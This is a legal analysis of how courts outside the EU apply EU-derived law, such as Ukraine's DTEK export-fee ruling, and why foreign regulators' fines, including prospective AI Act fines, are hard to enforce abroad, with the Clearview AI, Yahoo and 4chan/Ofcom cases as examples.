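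Of the arrangements below, only the Windsor Framework puts a government directly under the EU's own enforcement bodies.

| Treaty | Who supervises | Who interprets the rules | Consequence of a breach | What national courts do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEA | EFTA Surveillance Authority | EFTA Court, generally following the Court of Justice | Binding judgment but no fine for a state; fines for companies in some fields | Apply the rules and may ask the EFTA Court for a non-binding opinion |
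| Energy Community | Secretariat | Ministerial Council, following the Court of Justice | Finding of breach; loss of voting or other rights in serious cases | Interpret the rules alone |
| EU–Ukraine Association Agreement | Commission and joint bodies, with no independent authority | Arbitration panel; Court of Justice on EU law | Loss of trade benefits | Decide cases between people, companies and the state, without references to the Court of Justice |
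| Windsor Framework | Commission | Court of Justice | Court case and possible fine for the UK | Apply listed EU laws directly and can refer questions |
| Most current Swiss agreements | Each side in its own territory; joint committees | Each side's own courts | Political pressure or lost market access | Interpret the rules alone |
| New Swiss package, if approved | Each side in its own territory; joint committees | Arbitration tribunal; Court of Justice on EU law | Proportionate countermeasures | Apply the rules without references to the Court of Justice |

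## How courts outside the EU apply EU-derived law

Judges in Ukraine and Serbia apply national laws that their parliaments based on EU law, and treaties that repeat EU rules. No EU court supervises them. The weight they give an EU rule depends on the national constitution and on how willing they are to follow EU law.

### Direct effect, consistent interpretation and persuasive authority

A treaty or law has **direct effect** if a person can rely on it in a national court without further legislation. Suppose a treaty between Serbia and the EU forbids new customs duties and a customs office charges one anyway. An importer can cite the treaty, and the judge can set the duty aside. This requires a constitution that makes treaties part of national law. For a treaty to prevail over a conflicting statute, the constitution must also rank treaties above statutes. The treaty's wording must be precise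 enough for a judge to apply as it stands, as with a ban on new duties but not a promise to "endeavour" to align national law.

Outside the EU, the treaty rather than EU legislation normally has direct effect. The AI Act cannot have direct effect in Ukraine because no treaty makes it binding there.

**Consistent interpretation** is weaker. The judge applies national law and, where its wording allows more than one reading, chooses the one that agrees with the outside rule. If a Serbian statute copied from the AI Act required "adequate" protection for a model, a judge in Belgrade could look at how the Court of Justice had interpreted that word. If the statute plainly differed from the Act, the judge would have to follow the statute. The constitution only has to let judges read statutes this way, although a treaty or statute can require them to.

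**Persuasive authority** means that a judge cites EU law as a good argument, much as he might cite a professor. He needs no constitutional provision to do so, and other judges can ignore the same source.

The constitutions of most candidate countries allow direct effect. Under Article 9 of Ukraine's constitution, treaties that parliament has approved are part of national legislation, and a separate statute gives them priority over other laws. *The Unfulfilled Potential of Stabilisation and Association Agreements Before SEE Courts* (Mataija, 2015) found that treaties have direct effect and priority over national law in Albania, North Macedonia, Montenegro and Serbia. Turkey's constitution gives treaties the force of law but expressly puts only human rights treaties above statutes.

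### Russian and Ukrainian courts before 2011

The best-known study of the question is Petrov and Kalinichenko's *The Europeanization of Third Country Judiciaries* (2011). They compared the EU's policies towards Russia and Ukraine, then examined judgments that cited EU law or the country's 1990s treaty with the EU, the Partnership and Cooperation Agreement. They knew of more than 20 Russian cases that applied the agreement and about 100 with some link to EU law. They did not take a random sample, so the study cannot show how often judges ignored EU law when they could have used it.

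Courts in Russia and Ukraine gave their countries' agreements with the EU direct effect in some economic disputes. In 2005, for example, a Moscow commercial court held in a case involving Volvo that the intellectual property rules in Russia's agreement took priority over Russian legislation. Ukraine's High Commercial Court likewise applied Ukraine's agreement over conflicting national rules on how to treat EU companies.

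EU legislation and Court of Justice rulings carried less weight. Petrov and Kalinichenko concluded that judges used them only sporadically, and mainly as persuasive authority. Ukraine's Constitutional Court cited an EU directive on equal treatment in a 2007 case about the retirement age of civil servants, but did not explain why. In 2008 a Russian prisoner asked his country's highest ordinary court to apply the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court refused because Russia was not an EU member.

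In a more unusual example, an administrative court in Kyiv relied in 2008 on *van Duyn v Home Office* (1974), in which the Court of Justice let a Dutch Scientologist rely on a directive after Britain had refused her entry. The Kyiv court read the ruling to mean that people may rely on a state's commitments, and applied it to disability benefits and to compensation for people who had worked at Chernobyl after the disaster. No EU rule governed these payments, so *van Duyn* was only persuasive authority, but the court used it to reject the state's excuse that parliament had passed no specific law. Other Ukrainian judgments repeated the passage, and *Application of the Judgments of the Court of Justice* (2024) calls the use of the case in Ukraine a "phenomenon".

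Petrov and Kalinichenko thought the agreements encouraged judges to look at EU law by giving them a legal reason to do so. Training also encouraged them. Between 2005 and 2008, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe held about 25 workshops for some 600 Ukrainian administrative judges.

Petrov and Kalinichenko also argue that EU rulings such as *Simutenkov* (2005) encouraged Russian courts to reciprocate by treating European companies equally well. Igor Simutenkov, a Russian footballer in Spain, challenged a rule limiting how many players from outside the EU a club could field. The Court of Justice held that he could rely directly on the EU–Russia agreement's ban on discrimination in working conditions. The reciprocity argument is plausible, but Petrov and Kalinichenko cite no Russian judgment that gives reciprocity as its reason, and a Russian court had already applied the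 agreement in 1998.

Most judges were poorly prepared to apply EU law, having trained under the Soviet system, whose courts hardly ever applied international treaties. Many knew little EU law and preferred to read rules literally, whereas the Court of Justice often interprets them by their purpose. Both judiciaries also had a reputation for corruption and political bias, and in surveys 40% of Ukrainian judges admitted that someone had offered them a bribe. A judgment that refers to EU law may therefore have been decided on other grounds.

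### What has changed since

Petrov and Kalinichenko considered the European Convention on Human Rights a stronger influence on Russian courts than Russia's agreement with the EU. Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022 and then stopped being a party to the Convention.

Ukraine's duty to align its laws with EU law has become stronger. *Switching Gear* (Komarova and Łazowski, 2023) explains that the old agreement only obliged Ukraine to try to align its laws, whereas the Association Agreement obliges it to achieve results. Candidate status has since extended that duty to the entire acquis, the full body of EU law.

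Taylor Wessing (2018), a law firm, describes a case in which a Ukrainian court applied the newer treaty, the Association Agreement, over a national statute. The dispute was about how long a trade mark must go unused before a court may cancel it. The statute set the period at three years and the agreement set it at five. The court applied the five-year period, reasoning that this part of the agreement did not provide for gradual implementation and so had had direct force since 1 September 2017.

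Ukraine's courts are short of judges, however. The Bingham Centre, a British institute that studies the rule of law, cites official figures showing 2,255 vacant judicial posts at the start of December 2025. In the first ten months of that year, 193 judges left office, most by resigning.

### The electricity export charge

The strongest use of EU law by a Ukrainian court so far is case 910/9627/20, which the Grand Chamber of the Supreme Court decided on 3 August 2022. Ukrenergo, the state company that runs the high-voltage grid, charged the energy company DTEK Zakhidenergo a transmission fee on its electricity exports after the energy regulator extended the fee to exporters. DTEK sued to stop the charges and won in the lower courts.

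In 2021 the Supreme Court contradicted itself. Its commercial division sided with exporters twice that year, but in September its administrative division upheld the regulator's rules in a separate case and refused to consider the Court of Justice ruling the exporters relied on. Badanova (2022), in *EU Law in Non-EU Countries*, reports that the commercial division then passed the DTEK case to the Grand Chamber to settle the conflict.

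The Ukrainian Supreme Court's own summary sets out the Grand Chamber's reasoning:

1. Ukraine had joined the Energy Community, which extends EU energy law to its neighbours. Article 41 of its treaty bans customs duties on electricity traded between the parties, and measures with the same effect. Under Article 9 of the Constitution, Ukrainian courts had to apply that ban.
2. Ukraine's Electricity Market Law tells courts to take account of Court of Justice rulings and of the practice of the Energy Community Secretariat, the treaty's investigator.
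3. Court of Justice rulings therefore help to establish what the EU rules behind the Ukrainian law mean. Courts should consider the principles in them even when the case concerned another country, as they already do with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.
4. The Secretariat cannot compel governments to do anything, but it monitors whether they keep the treaty. Its official conclusions are therefore relevant, and in May 2020 it had criticised this very tariff.
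5. The fee worked like a customs duty and had no justification. The Grand Chamber dismissed Ukrenergo's appeal.

The Court of Justice ruling was *FENS* (2018), about a Slovak charge on exported electricity. The Court's *Member States may not impose a charge on the export of electricity* (2018) explains that Slovakia had charged one supplier about €6.8 million for using its grid. Slovakia argued that electricity used in Slovakia carried an identical charge. The Court replied that consumers paid that charge at a different stage of the market, whereas exporters paid theirs because the electricity crossed a border. It held that a charge on using the grid counts as a charge on the electricity itself, and that EU law allows no justification for such a charge.

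Article 41 of the Energy Community Treaty differs slightly from the EU rule applied in *FENS*. It allows some restrictions on grounds such as public security, so the Grand Chamber could not rely on *FENS* alone and also had to find that Ukraine's fee was unjustified.

In this case, Article 41 had direct effect because it is a binding treaty rule. The judges used *FENS* to interpret that rule and the Electricity Market Law, and they had a statutory duty to consider it. That duty gave *FENS* more weight than persuasive authority, but it did not require the judges to follow the ruling.

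Badanova welcomes the method but criticises the result. The Secretariat had accepted that Ukrenergo could recover the cost of carrying electricity across borders, but objected to the part of the fee that paid for domestic policies, including support for renewable energy. The Grand Chamber released DTEK from the whole fee, leaving Ukrenergo without dedicated income for a service it was providing. In the court's defence, Ukrainian law did not provide for a separate cross-border fee, and judges could hardly design one. But they followed the EU sources only in finding a breach, not in deciding the remedy.

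The ruling also left the administrative division's earlier judgment in place, so the regulator's rules survived a direct challenge even though DTEK did not have to pay under them.

### Cautious references in other Ukrainian cases

Badanova examined almost 150 Supreme Court rulings on Ukraine's energy laws and found that only a few tested the provisions that refer to EU practice.

Outside energy cases, the court has been more careful. In April 2024, in a dispute between the drug makers Darnytsia and Lubnyfarm, the Grand Chamber cited a Court of Justice ruling on acquiescence from a case about the two Budweiser beers. Under this doctrine, a trade mark owner who tolerates a similar mark for long enough may lose the right to object. Ukrainian law has no such doctrine. According to the Ukrainian Judiciary's *Secretary of the Grand Chamber of the Supreme Court* (2025), the court cited the ruling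 only as an illustration, not as a source of law.

In case 910/8781/23, the Grand Chamber held that the five-year period of non-use after which a trade mark lapses does not restart when the mark changes hands. It supported this with an EU regulation and a ruling that use by any owner during the period counts. This comes closer to consistent interpretation, because the EU sources helped confirm a reading of Ukrainian law.

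The judges have been most hesitant about state aid, meaning subsidies that may distort competition. Kostiantyn Pilkov, the Grand Chamber judge who reported on these developments at a 2024 legal conference, said the court wanted to avoid fixing interpretations it would have to change once EU rulings bound Ukraine in every field. He also warned that none of the court's references except the one in the DTEK case amounted to a full application of EU law. The Ukrainian Judiciary's *Reference to the case law of the EU Court of Justice* (2024) quotes him as calling them a kind of "inoculation".

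If judges share Pilkov's caution and wait for accession before they develop the law on state aid, companies have little guidance in the meantime. But a mistaken precedent could be worse, since lower courts would follow it for years.

The court's public position has changed little since. In May 2026 another Grand Chamber judge, Vitalii Urkevych, said that Court of Justice rulings are an important guideline and that Ukrainian courts "may" take their principles into account (the Ukrainian Judiciary's *Judge of the Grand Chamber of the Supreme Court presents examples* (2026)). He illustrated this with the same three cases he had used the year before. The practice is more developed in intellectual property, where the commercial division published a review of its 2023 to 2025 rulings in light of EU case law (SUD.UA's *The Commercial Cassation Court of the Supreme Court has prepared a review* (2026)).

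### Courts in the Western Balkans and Turkey

Balkan courts have had similar opportunities because their countries' association agreements with the EU contain many precise trade rules. In *Makpetrol*, a court in Skopje disapplied two by-laws that imposed customs duties contrary to North Macedonia's agreement, and even declared them no longer in force. The Constitutional Court in Tirana used Albania's agreement with the EU against a government decision that favoured domestic diesel over imports.

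These are exceptions. Mataija, who drew on reports from each country, found no other ordinary court that had set aside national law because of such an agreement. He found none in Serbia, but its agreement had entered into force only in 2013, two years before he published.

Mataija found that courts readily looked to EU law when an agreement required them to in a particular field, above all competition. They were much less willing to treat a general promise to align national law as an instruction to judges. He suggests that many judges see a text as either binding or irrelevant, which leaves little room for persuasive authority. Before accession, some courts in the countries that joined the EU in 2004 had read similar promises more boldly and relied on them to apply EU law.

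A court can be inconsistent in applying EU law even when a legal text refers to it explicitly. Before Croatia joined the EU, its Administrative Court gave conflicting answers on how to use the association agreement in competition cases. *The Interpretative Effect of European Law* (Stanić, 2008) describes how the Constitutional Court resolved the conflict by accepting EU criteria as an aid to interpreting Croatian law.

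Article 66 of Turkey's 1995 customs union decision with the EU is a stronger instruction. It requires both sides to interpret the decision's provisions in line with Court of Justice rulings where those provisions match the EU's own treaty rules and concern goods in the customs union. It does not mention AI services or specify what a Turkish judge should do if a later statute conflicts with it.

### Does enforcement depend on national courts?

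These cases suggest an argument for putting national courts at the centre of enforcement:

1. An imported rule binds people in a country only through that country's own law.
2. No outside body has the power to compel anyone there.
3. A national judge therefore decides whether the rule has any effect.

Imported rules generally need domestic law to take effect. Article 41 applied to Ukrenergo because Ukraine had ratified the treaty and its constitution gave the treaty legal force. A scope clause such as the AI Act's is an exception, because it binds foreign companies under EU law itself.

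The EFTA Surveillance Authority fined Telenor, so it is too broad to say that outside bodies cannot act directly against companies. That claim is more accurate for Ukraine and Serbia, because the Energy Community's institutions cannot order a company to do anything.

An outside body can also influence national policy without legal power. In 2016 Ukraine raised regulated gas prices to meet the conditions of its support from the International Monetary Fund. Consumers' representatives challenged the decision, and lower courts sided with them. The courts upheld it after five years, by which time it had expired. Badanova's account suggests that the fund's conditions had more influence on what households paid than the judges did.

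Regulators usually act before judges do, so the conclusion that the judge decides is also incomplete. According to SUD.UA's *NERC Introduced New Tariff Rules for Interstate GTS Connections*, Ukraine's energy regulator issued its own decision adopting EU rules for allocating capacity on cross-border gas pipelines. Most companies will follow such rules without a lawsuit. In Serbia, the data protection commissioner found fault with the interior ministry's face-recognition plans without waiting for a judge.

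Governments and legislatures can also change the rules after a court has ruled. Ukraine's government has since adopted a plan to remove the renewable energy surcharge, the part of the transmission fee that the Secretariat had objected to. CMS's *Ukraine's new market coupling law advances integration with EU electricity market* explains that a new law has also widened the range of costs the fee may cover.

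Courts matter most when the public authority is itself the problem. DTEK could expect little help from the regulator, which had approved the fee. A court was the only domestic body that could check the regulator's rules against the treaty and exempt an exporter from the fee. Judges mainly review a regulator's decisions when it is competent and willing to act, but when it is weak or under political control, a lawsuit may be the only way to enforce the rule.

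A court can also weaken outside supervision. Ukrainian law required the government to consult the Energy Community Secretariat before adopting certain gas rules. When the government failed to do so, the Supreme Court told lower courts to determine the legal effect of consultation. An appeal court then found that no law set out how to consult and declined to annul the government's decision, so the breach had no consequence in that case, though the duty remained in force.

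### Why judges outside the EU cannot ask the Court of Justice

The *FENS* ruling began with a question that a district court in Bratislava sent to the Court of Justice under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Court's answer binds the court that asked and other national courts facing the same issue. Such questions made up 546 of the 806 cases that reached the Court in 2022 (Haletska and Savchuk, 2023, *Court of Justice of the European Union and Ukrainian Legal Order*).

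In the DTEK case, Ukraine's Supreme Court could not ask the EU's Court of Justice whether *FENS* applied to a treaty that, unlike EU law, allows some exceptions. Once Ukraine joins the EU, its courts will be able to ask such questions.

Normally, only courts in EU member states can refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice, because the procedure exists to keep EU law uniform among the states bound by it. The EU and another country can agree to extend the procedure, as the EU and the UK did for Northern Ireland. The EU's aviation agreement with the Western Balkans also provides for questions from courts there.

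A dispute between parties outside the EU can occasionally reach the Court of Justice of the European Union because of where it was arbitrated. *Republique de Moldavie* (2021) arose from a Ukrainian company's claim against Moldova over electricity sales. Arbitrators had heard the claim in Paris, so a French court reviewed their award and could refer questions to the Court of Justice, which a Moldovan court could not have done.

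In human rights law, by contrast, Ukraine's Supreme Court can ask the European Court of Human Rights for an advisory opinion. In March 2026 it received one in a dispute between a monastery and a former nun over her right to live in a convent. The opinion was not binding, but the judges had an answer to their question before they decided the case.

Without such a channel, two countries' laws can drift apart even if they start with identical words. Suppose Ukraine copied the AI Act's requirement that developers test frontier models with "state of the art" methods. A Ukrainian court might decide that this meant the methods most developers use. The Court of Justice might later decide that it meant the best methods available. Every court in the EU would have to follow the second reading, but Ukrainian courts could keep the first until a higher court or parliament changed it. An EU amendment would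 widen the gap if Ukraine did not copy it.

A court outside the EU can be right to read EU-derived law differently from the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice has held that the same words can have a narrower meaning in an association agreement than in the EU's treaties, because the agreement has more modest aims. A judge in North Macedonia who follows EU case law exactly may therefore give an importer more than the agreement requires.

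### What a judge would need to apply a technical AI duty

None of the cases above required a judge to decide whether an AI model was safe. Suppose Ukraine copied the AI Act's duty to evaluate frontier models and a developer tested its model poorly.

Someone would first have to bring a case, and courts generally hear only people whose own rights or interests are at stake, a requirement called standing. DTEK had bills to show, but a resident of Kyiv who fears that a model could help someone make a weapon has not yet suffered a loss. Even if Ukraine copied the AI Act word for word, this problem would remain, because the Act lets people complain to authorities but creates no special right to sue a model provider. Parliament could give consumer groups or a regulator the right to bring such cases. Otherwise, the most likely claimant would be a developer challenging a regulator's order.

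The judge would then need evidence. In the DTEK case, the tariff was a public document and the fee appeared in the parties' own paperwork. A company's records of how it trained and tested a frontier model are usually on its own servers, often in California. A Ukrainian court could order a party to produce them, but might struggle to enforce the order against a company with no office in the country.

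Courts would need experts to explain whether the tests were good enough. Those experts would need access to the model, and many people with the right experience work for the developers or depend on them for research. Competition law, which also requires technical judgment, gives some idea of the difficulty. *Primena odredaba Sporazuma o stabilizaciji i pridruživanju o zaštiti konkurencije*, a study of Serbian courts, reports that judges face short deadlines, lack translated material, know too little competition law, and have no authority to which they can refer questions.

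Courts would find some AI duties much easier to apply than others. A judge can decide whether a developer reported an incident by the deadline, or released a model without completing the tests its own safety framework required. It is far harder to decide whether a test for biological weapons risk met the state of the art.

A statute could help judges by identifying existing analysis for them to consider. In the DTEK case, the Grand Chamber had the Secretariat's analysis of the tariff to draw on, and the Electricity Market Law directed courts to consider the Secretariat's practice. A Ukrainian AI law could similarly direct courts to take account of any decisions the Commission published on the same model.

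## Whether courts abroad will enforce a foreign regulator's orders

The Ukrainian judges who freed DTEK from its export fee were applying a treaty that Ukraine had ratified. A court that collected a foreign regulator's fine would instead be using its own state's power on behalf of another government. If the European Commission fined a developer in Texas under the AI Act and the developer refused to pay, an American judge would very probably decline to collect the money, under a rule about two hundred years old.

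### The rule against enforcing foreign public law

In *The Antelope* (1825), the US Supreme Court decided a case about a slave ship that an American patrol had captured off Florida. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." American courts therefore could not confiscate a foreign ship for breaking its own country's ban on the slave trade, however good that ban was.

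English courts apply the same rule to taxes. In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), a British company had sold its electricity business in Delhi and gone into liquidation in England, and India claimed tax on the sale. The House of Lords rejected the claim. Lord Keith reasoned that collecting a tax is an exercise of sovereign power, so enforcing India's claim would let it exercise that power in England. Lawyers often add a third category, "other public law", for claims that only a government could bring, but courts disagree about how far it extends.

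Courts are more willing to help a foreign regulator recover money when it will compensate for a loss than when it will punish the defendant. In *United States v Ivey* (1996), an Ontario court made Canadian defendants repay the US government for cleaning up a waste site in Michigan, because the claim was for reimbursement and not punishment. In *SEC v Manterfield* (2009), the English Court of Appeal froze a man's assets to help the American securities regulator, which planned to return the money to defrauded investors. A fine under the AI Act punishes the developer and compensates nobody, so the old rule against enforcing foreign penalties applies to it.

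Modern treaties and statutes on foreign judgments keep the rule in place. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which binds the EU, the UK and Ukraine among others, covers only "civil or commercial matters" and expressly excludes revenue, customs and administrative matters. A government agency can still use it to enforce an ordinary commercial debt. The law firm Katten doubts that the Convention would help Ofcom, the British communications regulator, collect its fines abroad. The United States has signed the Convention but not ratified it. Most American states have adopted one of two model statutes on foreign money judgments, both of which exclude fines and other penalties. A judge may still choose to enforce a foreign fine, but neither statute requires it. The Commission would face a further difficulty, because its fines are administrative decisions and these statutes cover judgments.

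The rule against enforcing other countries' taxes and fines can seem to favour companies that profit from a market while ignoring its laws. The usual defence is that judges should not have to decide which foreign governments deserve their help. Governments can still agree to help each other, and many tax treaties now commit them to collecting one another's taxes, but no treaty commits them to collecting fines under the AI Act.

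### Clearview AI

The clearest test so far concerns a New York company, Clearview AI, which copied billions of photographs from the internet so that police forces could search them for a face. Five European authorities fined it for breaking data protection law:

| Authority | Announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
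| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the first decision |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU fines total €95.7 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. The company says it has no office or customers in the EU, and its chief legal officer called the Dutch fine unenforceable. The Dutch authority responded by looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, the privacy group that Max Schrems founded, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, and a criminal case could affect managers who want to travel to Europe.

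Clearview appealed against its British fine, and in October 2023 a first-instance tribunal cancelled it. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's service was connected with monitoring people in the UK, but held that the law did not cover it because the customers were foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed this ruling. It held that a private company cannot rely on the exclusion for what foreign states do, and it sent the case back for a decision on the rest of Clearview's appeal. These rulings concern whether British law applies to Clearview. Even if the regulator wins the rest of the case, the fine will be a British debt, and Clearview has no assets in Britain that could be seized to pay it.

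Clearview has been more accommodating in the United States, where courts can reach its assets. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave Americans who had sued over their photographs a 23% stake in the company.

Czerniawski (2024), as summarised in AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026), found that the GDPR has been persistently difficult to enforce outside the EU and expects the AI Act to face similar obstacles. The Clearview case supports this view, but it is extreme because few companies that break EU rules have so little to lose in Europe.

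### Yahoo and the French auctions

A company that expects a foreign order may not want to wait for someone to enforce it. In 2000 LICRA, a French group that campaigns against racism and antisemitism, and a Jewish students' union sued Yahoo in Paris because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia for sale on its American auction site. The court ordered Yahoo to block French users from the auctions. Experts had told the court that Yahoo could identify about 70% of them from their internet addresses, and close to 90% if it also asked users where they were. The penalty for disobeying was 100,000 francs (about €15,000) a day.

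Yahoo asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable, and in 2001 the judge did so, ruling that enforcement would violate the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution. In 2006 an appeal court dismissed Yahoo's case by six votes to five, but the six disagreed on why. Three thought the French groups had too little connection with California to be sued there. The other three thought the case premature because nobody had tried to collect the penalty in the United States. They added that an American court was very unlikely to enforce it because it was penal.

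By then Yahoo had already banned most Nazi items from its auctions worldwide. It announced the ban in January 2001 and denied that the French order was the reason. If the order did influence Yahoo, LICRA got a broader ban than it had asked for without asking an American court to enforce the order.

### 4chan and Kiwi Farms against Ofcom

Britain's Online Safety Act requires websites with many British users to assess the risk of illegal content and keep children away from pornography. Ofcom applied it to 4chan, an American message board with no staff or servers abroad. 4chan had told advertisers that about 7% of its more than 20 million monthly visitors were British, according to the court's account in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026).

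4chan ignored Ofcom's demands for information. In August 2025, 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in Washington to stop the regulator from applying the Online Safety Act to them. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) lists the fines Ofcom then imposed on 4chan, which total £546,000. Ofcom fined the site £20,000 in October 2025, and daily penalties later added £6,000. In March 2026 it added £450,000 for missing age checks, £50,000 over the risk assessment and £20,000 over the site's terms of service.

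On 15 September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the forums' lawsuit against Ofcom under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which protects foreign governments and their agencies from most lawsuits in American courts. The Act's exception for commercial activity did not apply, because regulating websites is not something a private business does. He wrote that the forums had failed because they tried to "use American courts as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He did not decide whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights.

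Contreras also described what might happen if Ofcom came to the United States to collect. The forums would then have two defences:

- American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. Contreras cited *Matusevitch v Telnikoff* (1995), in which a federal court refused to enforce a British libel judgment.
- American courts need not enforce foreign penal judgments, even when the judgment is compatible with the Constitution.

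These remarks do not bind other judges, and neither side had argued the second defence. But that defence matters more for AI, because a developer could use it against a fine unrelated to speech, such as one for poor cybersecurity.

*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), written by 4chan's lawyer, treats the dispute as over in practice. Byrne relies on what Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on 20 October: if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money. She was speaking only about collecting the fines, which Ofcom has not dropped. Byrne also claims that Ofcom sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all of them his clients, refused. If he is right, the great majority did not openly refuse, even though Ofcom probably could not have collected a fine from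 many of them.

Ofcom's figures also show more providers changing their behaviour than paying their fines. By October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines, worth over £7 million, on 11 providers, and two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the money, according to Griffiths (2026) in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee. But nine of the 11 had either introduced the protections Ofcom wanted or withdrawn from the UK, Dawes said in LBC's *Ofcom ‘chasing down’ unpaid social media fines*. Behaviour is a fair measure for a law meant to protect people in Britain, though Ofcom has an obvious interest in preferring it, since a site that blocks British users does them less harm. It would be a poor measure for a frontier model, because a dangerous model that leaves the British market can still help someone attack Britain from abroad.

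### American bills against foreign orders

Congress has overridden foreign judgments before. The SPEECH Act of 2010 stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American protection for speech. Several newer proposals would extend this to other foreign restrictions on speech and would also let Americans sue the foreign government:

| Proposal | Who could sue | What the court could order |
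|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's GRANITE bill | Wyoming residents and companies, and Americans whose speech is on servers there | Damages of at least $1 million |
| Federal GRANITE Act | Americans whom a foreign state has punished or formally ordered to act | A declaration that the order is invalid |
| HOMEFRONT Act | Americans whom a foreign court has punished | $25,000, legal fees and an order to stop |

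Wyoming's House of Representatives passed the GRANITE Act by 46 votes to 12 in February 2026. Allaire (2026), in *Wyoming’s GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come*, explains that the bill is limited because only Congress can remove a foreign state's immunity. A Wyoming court could refuse to enforce a British fine but would struggle to hear a claim against Ofcom. The two federal bills would create an exception to immunity, but Congress had not passed either when the Cato Institute's *The GRANITE Act* argued for them in November 2026.

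Allaire adds that the European Commission may be even harder to sue than Ofcom because, in his view, a separate statute on international organisations governs its immunity. This is debatable because in 2014 a federal appeals court treated the European Community, the EU's predecessor, as an instrumentality of foreign states.

For frontier AI, the ban on enforcement would change little. American courts would probably already refuse to enforce an AI Act fine, and the bills cover only orders that restrict protected speech. An order to guard a model's parameters against theft would not qualify, though an order to stop a model from writing manipulative political messages might. The right to sue would change more, because a developer could go to court as soon as it received such an order, before anyone tried to enforce it.

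The Cato Institute concedes that none of this would protect a company with assets in Europe, and the bills would leave companies free to comply. The EU's 1996 blocking statute goes further by forbidding European companies to comply with certain American sanctions.

### When a company changes its product for everyone

Suppose OpenAI trained a model to refuse some requests for political persuasion to satisfy the EU's AI Office about harmful manipulation, and then sold the same model in Ohio. An American user might feel that a European regulator had restricted what he could write. *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gmeiner, 2026), a master's thesis, argues that he has a constitutional grievance but no legal case.

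The obstacle to a First Amendment challenge is the "state action" requirement. The First Amendment restrains American government bodies, and none of them told OpenAI to change the model in Ohio. EU law required the change only for the European market, and the company extended it to save money. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) that a private company does not become a state actor merely by hosting other people's speech. Suing the European Commission would not help, since the First Amendment does not bind it and it would claim immunity. OpenAI could even argue that the First Amendment protects its own choices about what its model says, although courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech.

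The First Amendment would apply if an American legislature copied the EU rule, and Gmeiner thinks several of the AI Act's main duties would be at serious risk of being struck down. Her description of the First Amendment as a near-absolute constraint is too strong for many of them. American courts allow some laws requiring companies to disclose plain facts about their products, and a duty to secure servers hardly concerns speech. The First Amendment would also apply if an American court were asked to enforce an EU order, because the court is part of the government.

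The federal government has tried a different approach that doesn't require a constitutional claim. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned more than a dozen technology companies about censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to satisfy foreign governments. He argued that this could deceive customers and so break American consumer law. A company might reply that it had not deceived its customers because it had told them what it was doing.

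### What a regulator can do without a foreign court

A regulator that expects no help abroad can still use its power at home, where it has four main options:

1. It can seize assets. Under the EU's founding treaties, a Commission decision ordering a company to pay is enforceable in every member state, and a national authority checks only that the document is genuine. Bailiffs can then go after bank accounts and money that local customers owe the company. Griffiths calls the equivalent British process "relatively straightforward".
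2. It can act against people or companies connected with the offender. A subsidiary is legally separate, so its assets are not automatically available to pay its parent's fine, and the French court in the Yahoo case expressly spared Yahoo's French subsidiary. The AI Office can question a provider's authorised representative but cannot fine it.
3. It can restrict the product. If a provider ignores an order to withdraw its model from the EU market, someone has to block access, which does little about copies that people have already downloaded.
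4. It can put pressure on companies that the offender needs, such as app stores, payment firms and cloud hosts. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek to Apple and Google as illegal content. Apple and Google have large businesses in Germany and cannot ignore German law as easily as DeepSeek can.

Brazil used most of these tools against the social network X in 2024. X had refused to block certain accounts and closed its Brazilian office after a Supreme Court judge threatened to arrest its representative. The judge had X blocked nationwide and took about 18 million reais from the Brazilian accounts of X and of Starlink, a separate company that Elon Musk also controlled. X paid its fines, appointed a new representative and was back online after about five weeks. Brazil did not need an American court to enforce its orders, but its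 methods were harsh, and taking one company's money to pay another's fine would be much harder to defend under EU law.

Other regulators have narrower powers. Ofcom can ask a British court to cut a website off from payment firms and advertisers or to have it blocked, but only while the site is still breaking the rules. A site that starts blocking British users can therefore avoid these orders even if it never pays its fine. Griffiths wants Parliament to make non-payment sufficient grounds for an order. EU product safety law, which also covers AI systems, lets authorities require restrictions on access to an unsafe product's website as a last resort. The AI Act's rules on models are directed at the provider and contain no express power over app stores or hosts.

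### Two developers

Suppose a California developer has an office in Dublin and €1.5 billion a year in sales to European customers, and the Commission fines it €200 million for failing to test a model properly. The developer can challenge the fine at the Court of Justice, but if it loses and still refuses to pay, the Commission can have its European income seized. Two months of payments from European customers, about €250 million, would cover the fine. A ruling in California that the fine was unenforceable there would not protect any of that money.

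Suppose a developer in Texas gives away its model's parameters on a public download site. It earns nothing in the EU and has no staff, bank account or representative there. The Commission fines it €5 million, and the developer ignores the fine. The Commission can ask the download site to remove the model, which might work if the site has an office in Paris. But it would need an American court to collect the fine, and the court would very probably refuse. The Commission would also need an American court to force the developer to hand over its test records, so it could struggle even to establish what the developer had done wrong.

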